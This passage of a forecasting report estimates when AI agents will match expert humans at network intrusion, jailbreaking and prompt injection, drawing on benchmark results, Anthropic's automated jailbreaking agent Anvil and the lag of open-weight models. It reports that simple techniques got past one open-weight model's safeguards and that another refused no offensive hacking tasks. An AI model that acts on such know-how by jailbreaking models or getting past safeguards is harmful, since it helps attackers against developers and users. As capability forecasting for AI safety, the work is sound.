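| Dean, April 2025 | Cybench at 80% by December 2025 | 82% |
| Dean, April 2025 | Cybench at 100% by December 2026 | 100% on 35 of 40 tasks by April 2026 |
| Dean, April 2025 | Hacking horizon of 5 hours by December 2026 | Unresolved, probably close |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Automated jailbreaking beats the bounty crowd by January 2027 | Met in October 2026, in Anthropic's own judgement |

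Hacking ability seems to have kept roughly to Dean's schedule through 2026, although nobody can strictly resolve the hacking horizon because nobody has timed top five-person teams on a representative set of tasks. Dividing one person's time by five gives a rough conversion, assuming the team can split the work perfectly. Lyptus Research's results for early 2026, as The Decoder reports them, then become 37 minutes or about two hours of team time, depending on the token limit, compared with the little over an hour that Dean's schedule implied. In May, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a 20-hour network attack from the UK AI Security Institute that would take a team four hours, in six of ten attempts. The same version solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack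 simulations*.

That gives only limited support to the schedule's later dates. From December 2025 to December 2026, Dean's horizon doubles every 4.6 months, almost the same as AISI's later estimate of 4.7. It then rises from 5 hours to 400 by August 2027, whereas a doubling time of 4.7 months would give only about 16. The forecasts differ because Dean assumes that AI will greatly accelerate AI research during 2027, and the hacking results of 2026 do not test that assumption.

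The scenario's creators later checked their other predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and found that quantitative measures moved at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025. A forecaster who slowed the hacking dates by the same factor would have been wrong about Cybench. The creators judged AI very strong at helping people hack but were unsure how well it hacked alone. AISI's network tests have since removed much of that doubt for undefended systems.

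Some safety researchers also predicted that red teaming would be among the easier safety tasks to automate, and threat modelling among the harder ones. This prediction has no date or threshold, so it cannot be judged true or false, but events in 2026 fit it well. Agents improved fastest at finding attacks that achieve goals people had set, and choosing those goals is still a bottleneck.

### When an ability exists and when someone shows it

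An agent may be able to do something for months before anyone demonstrates it in public. Mythos Preview is an example. Epoch AI says that some outside tests used an early internal version, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The April version that went to Anthropic's partners was much stronger, but this became clear only when AISI and others tested it. Scores on many of the benchmarks were also too close to the maximum to show the difference.

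A forecast could use at least three dates for Anthropic's jailbreaking agent Anvil: when it beat the bounty entries (6 October 2026 at the latest), when Anthropic announced this (19 October), and when an independent demonstration takes place, which has not happened yet. A developer planning its defences should care most about when Anvil beat the entries, but a public forecasting question usually has to use the date of the independent demonstration.

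Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80% chance that agents can beat the best independent team by the end of 2027. Suppose also that, if they can, there is a 40% chance that an outside body will have tested this and published the result by then. The chance of a published result showing that agents can beat the team is then 0.80 × 0.40, or 32%.

The 40% must allow for how late in the year the ability might arrive. The table shows one way to get it.

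| When agents become able | Chance | Chance of outside publication by the end of 2027 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| By mid-2027 | 50% | 55% | 27.5% |
| Second half of 2027 | 30% | 15% | 4.5% |
| Later or never | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | – | 32% |

If 2027 ends without such a publication, the forecaster should lower the probability that agents can do it only from 80% to about 71%. This is 48/68, where 48% was the chance that agents would have the ability but no one would publish it, and 68% was the chance of no publication for any reason.

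Cost is one reason to expect slow publication. Ten teams of three, working full time for a month at the $200 an hour that the Stanford professionals earned, would cost about $960,000. Outside testers also need access that developers control. Anthropic's roadmap targets 15 December 2026 for a proposal on how governments can support deeper access for independent evaluators. Deeper access could raise the 40% without changing the 80%.

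### When outsiders get the same ability

The leading developers' agents run on closed models, some of them unreleased. Outsiders who cannot get versions of those models without safeguards have to wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimates this delay for hacking. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give scores of 157 for GPT-5.4 (March) and 162 for GPT-5.5 (April), but warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

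Open-weight models trail the frontier by less in general ability than in hacking. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the general gap at 93 days on 3 December, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists earlier estimates of three and four months. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the gap fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. The mid-2026 gap was four months on narrow tasks and nearly seven on long network attacks.

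The figure of six to seven months describes the gap in mid-October. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 came out in August. Closed models had passed its score in April, so outsiders waited only about four months. The gap then widened while they waited for the next open-weight release. A forecaster can use four months as an optimistic delay and six or seven as a cautious one.

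With a six-month delay, outsiders would have an ability by the end of 2027 only if closed models had it by the middle of that year, which has a 50% chance in the illustration above. The probabilities for the end of 2027 are therefore 80% for a leading developer's agent, about 50% for outsiders and 32% for a published outside test.

Hacking with open-weight models is already a practical concern. Ament and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per release. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also published an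 assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability.

The lag could be shorter for finding jailbreaks, because the attacking model's refusals matter so much. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. For an outsider, a model that is six months behind but doesn't refuse may be a better attacker than a closed model with its safeguards on. It can also be much cheaper. AISI puts a long network-attack run at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so outsiders can afford more attempts.

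Other differences would make the lag longer. A hacking benchmark stays the same while open-weight models catch up, but developers keep strengthening their safeguards. An open-weight model that could have broken April's safeguards may fail against October's. Outsiders also lack classifier scores, risk account bans, and have no equivalent of the training run that produced GPT-Red. AISI found the larger lag on long attacks, and some of Anvil's attacks took thousands of messages. Three to twelve months is a reasonable working range for the lag in jailbreaking, with the top half more likely for well-defended targets.

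### Working through one forecast

One version of the question, applied here to network intrusion, requires an agent to match the best of ten expert teams on equal terms.

1. Start from the record. The closest comparisons gave both sides similar access. At Stanford, an agent using 2025 models came second to one of ten professionals. At Codegate in July 2026, an agent came 18th. Agents have improved greatly since the Stanford test, but neither result is a win over the best people. A fair starting point is a 35% chance that the best agent of December 2026 would already match the best team.
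2. Adjust for the trend. Nearly 13 months remain until the end of 2027. With doubling times of 4.7 to eight months, agents would by then complete tasks three to seven times as long. AISI's hardest network went from no successes to consistent success within a few months, and forecasters have underestimated hacking before. This raises the probability to about 80%.
3. Adjust for bottlenecks. The owner permits the attack and a program can check the result, so detection and judge error matter little. Unfamiliar systems are still a difficulty, and the human teams will have better AI tools too. This lowers the probability to about 75%.
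4. Add a range. Two forecasters who accept the same evidence could easily differ by 10 points on the first step, so 65% to 85% is more honest than a single number.

The answer could change completely depending on whether the third step lets human teams run the same attack agent. If it does, they start with everything the agent finds and add their own work, so the agent can tie only when people contribute nothing. The 75% assumes that teams may use ordinary AI assistants but not the competing agent, and the forecast question should say so.

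For jailbreaks, the same steps give a lower probability. No published test has compared a leading agent with experts who had equal access, trends in hacking ability do not reliably predict jailbreaking ability, and judges still make serious mistakes on specialist content.

### Probabilities for the five versions

The ranges below are judgements made for this report, not the output of a survey or statistical model. "Able" means that a leading developer's agent would pass the test if someone ran it. The last column is the product of the two before it. In the bounty-crowd version, the developer is the judge, so publication means that the developer reports the result.

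| Version | Even odds by | Able by the end of 2027 | Published by then, if able | Published by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median professional | Already | 90–97% | 50–70% | 45–68% |
| Bounty crowd, at a second developer | Already | 85–95% | 60–75% | 51–71% |
| Best experts, network intrusion | Mid-2027 | 65–85% | 25–40% | 16–34% |
| Best experts, jailbreaks and prompt injection | Late 2027 | 50–70% | 20–35% | 10–25% |
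| New weaknesses | Early 2028 | 35–60% | 15–25% | 5–15% |
| The whole job | 2029 | 20–40% | 10–20% | 2–8% |

Given the Stanford result, agents may already match the median professional at network intrusion. The main reason to hold off on the same conclusion for jailbreaks and prompt injection is that OpenAI and Anthropic gave their agents extra access in those tests. With only an hour and an ordinary account, a person who knows where to look might do better than an agent that normally relies on classifier scores.

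Anthropic has met the bounty-crowd version of the milestone for its biology classifiers. A second developer could follow quickly, since OpenAI's automated searches were already finding new jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra. The most likely cause of delay is a higher-paying bounty that attracts stronger human entries.

Agents might match the best experts early because success on a test tends to arrive all at once, as it did on AISI's Zero Energy network. If jailbreaking follows the same pattern, one model release in 2027 could be enough. Codegate is the best evidence for a later date, although 유 described it as the agent's first appearance in a Korean final, and a leading developer might have entered a stronger agent.

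The version about finding new weaknesses is harder to judge. People used a wider range of strategies than Anvil in the biology comparison, but that test compared severity, not variety. *PIPETTE* also showed that rewarding new ideas widens an attacker's range, which is a good reason to expect the gap to close within a year or two. But a hundred people bring different experience to a new product, while copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, so adding more copies would not help.

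Even odds that agents can do the whole job in 2029 may look late beside developers' own expectations. Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in some fields. An AI that could do that could probably also plan a red-teaming exercise. One reason for the later date is that deciding which harms matter depends partly on values. Another is that the agent would have to match a company's own red team, which will already be using the best agents available.

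### Signs to watch

A forecaster should decide in advance how far each result would move the probability. Suppose the forecast for jailbreaks is 60%, and Anthropic announces that it will run Anvil against new bounty entries with only an ordinary user's access. The forecaster thinks Anvil would win 80% of the time if agents are on course to match the best experts by the end of 2027, and 20% of the time if they are not. A win would multiply the odds by four, from 1.5 to 6, and raise the forecast to 86%. A loss would divide the odds by four and lower the forecast to 27%.

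These results would be the most informative:

- **An outside regrade of Anthropic's 24 comparisons.** If independent specialists agree with Anthropic, the bounty-crowd result becomes much safer. If they reverse several wins, every forecast for specialist jailbreaks should fall.
- **The next Codegate final, probably in July 2027.** A top-three finish by an agent working alone would be strong evidence for parity with expert teams in hacking. Another finish near the bottom would matter most if a leading developer had built the agent.
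- **A network test with active defenders.** AISI notes that its simulated networks have none, and that an attacker pays no penalty for setting off alerts. Success against defenders would bring forward the date for outsiders more than the date for a developer testing its own systems.
- **An open-weight model that finishes The Last Ones in more than half of its attempts.** A closed model did so in May 2026, so a lag of six to seven months implies an open-weight success around the end of the year. If none has managed it by spring 2027, the lag is longer on difficult attacks than Epoch AI's index suggests.
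- **Anthropic's goal of fully automated attack investigations, due on 1 January 2027.** The first version will look for possible hacking on some of its products. If it works, outsiders' agents will have fewer attempts before a ban, while Anthropic's own tests will be unaffected.
- **The number of strategies that only people find.** Anthropic could repeat its count with the next version of Anvil. If the agent's unique strategies outnumbered people's on a newly released system, the new-weaknesses version would become likely by the end of 2027.
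- **A contest in choosing threats.** Even a small trial in which agents and experts ranked the harms to test in a new product would improve the forecast for the whole job, which has the least evidence behind it.
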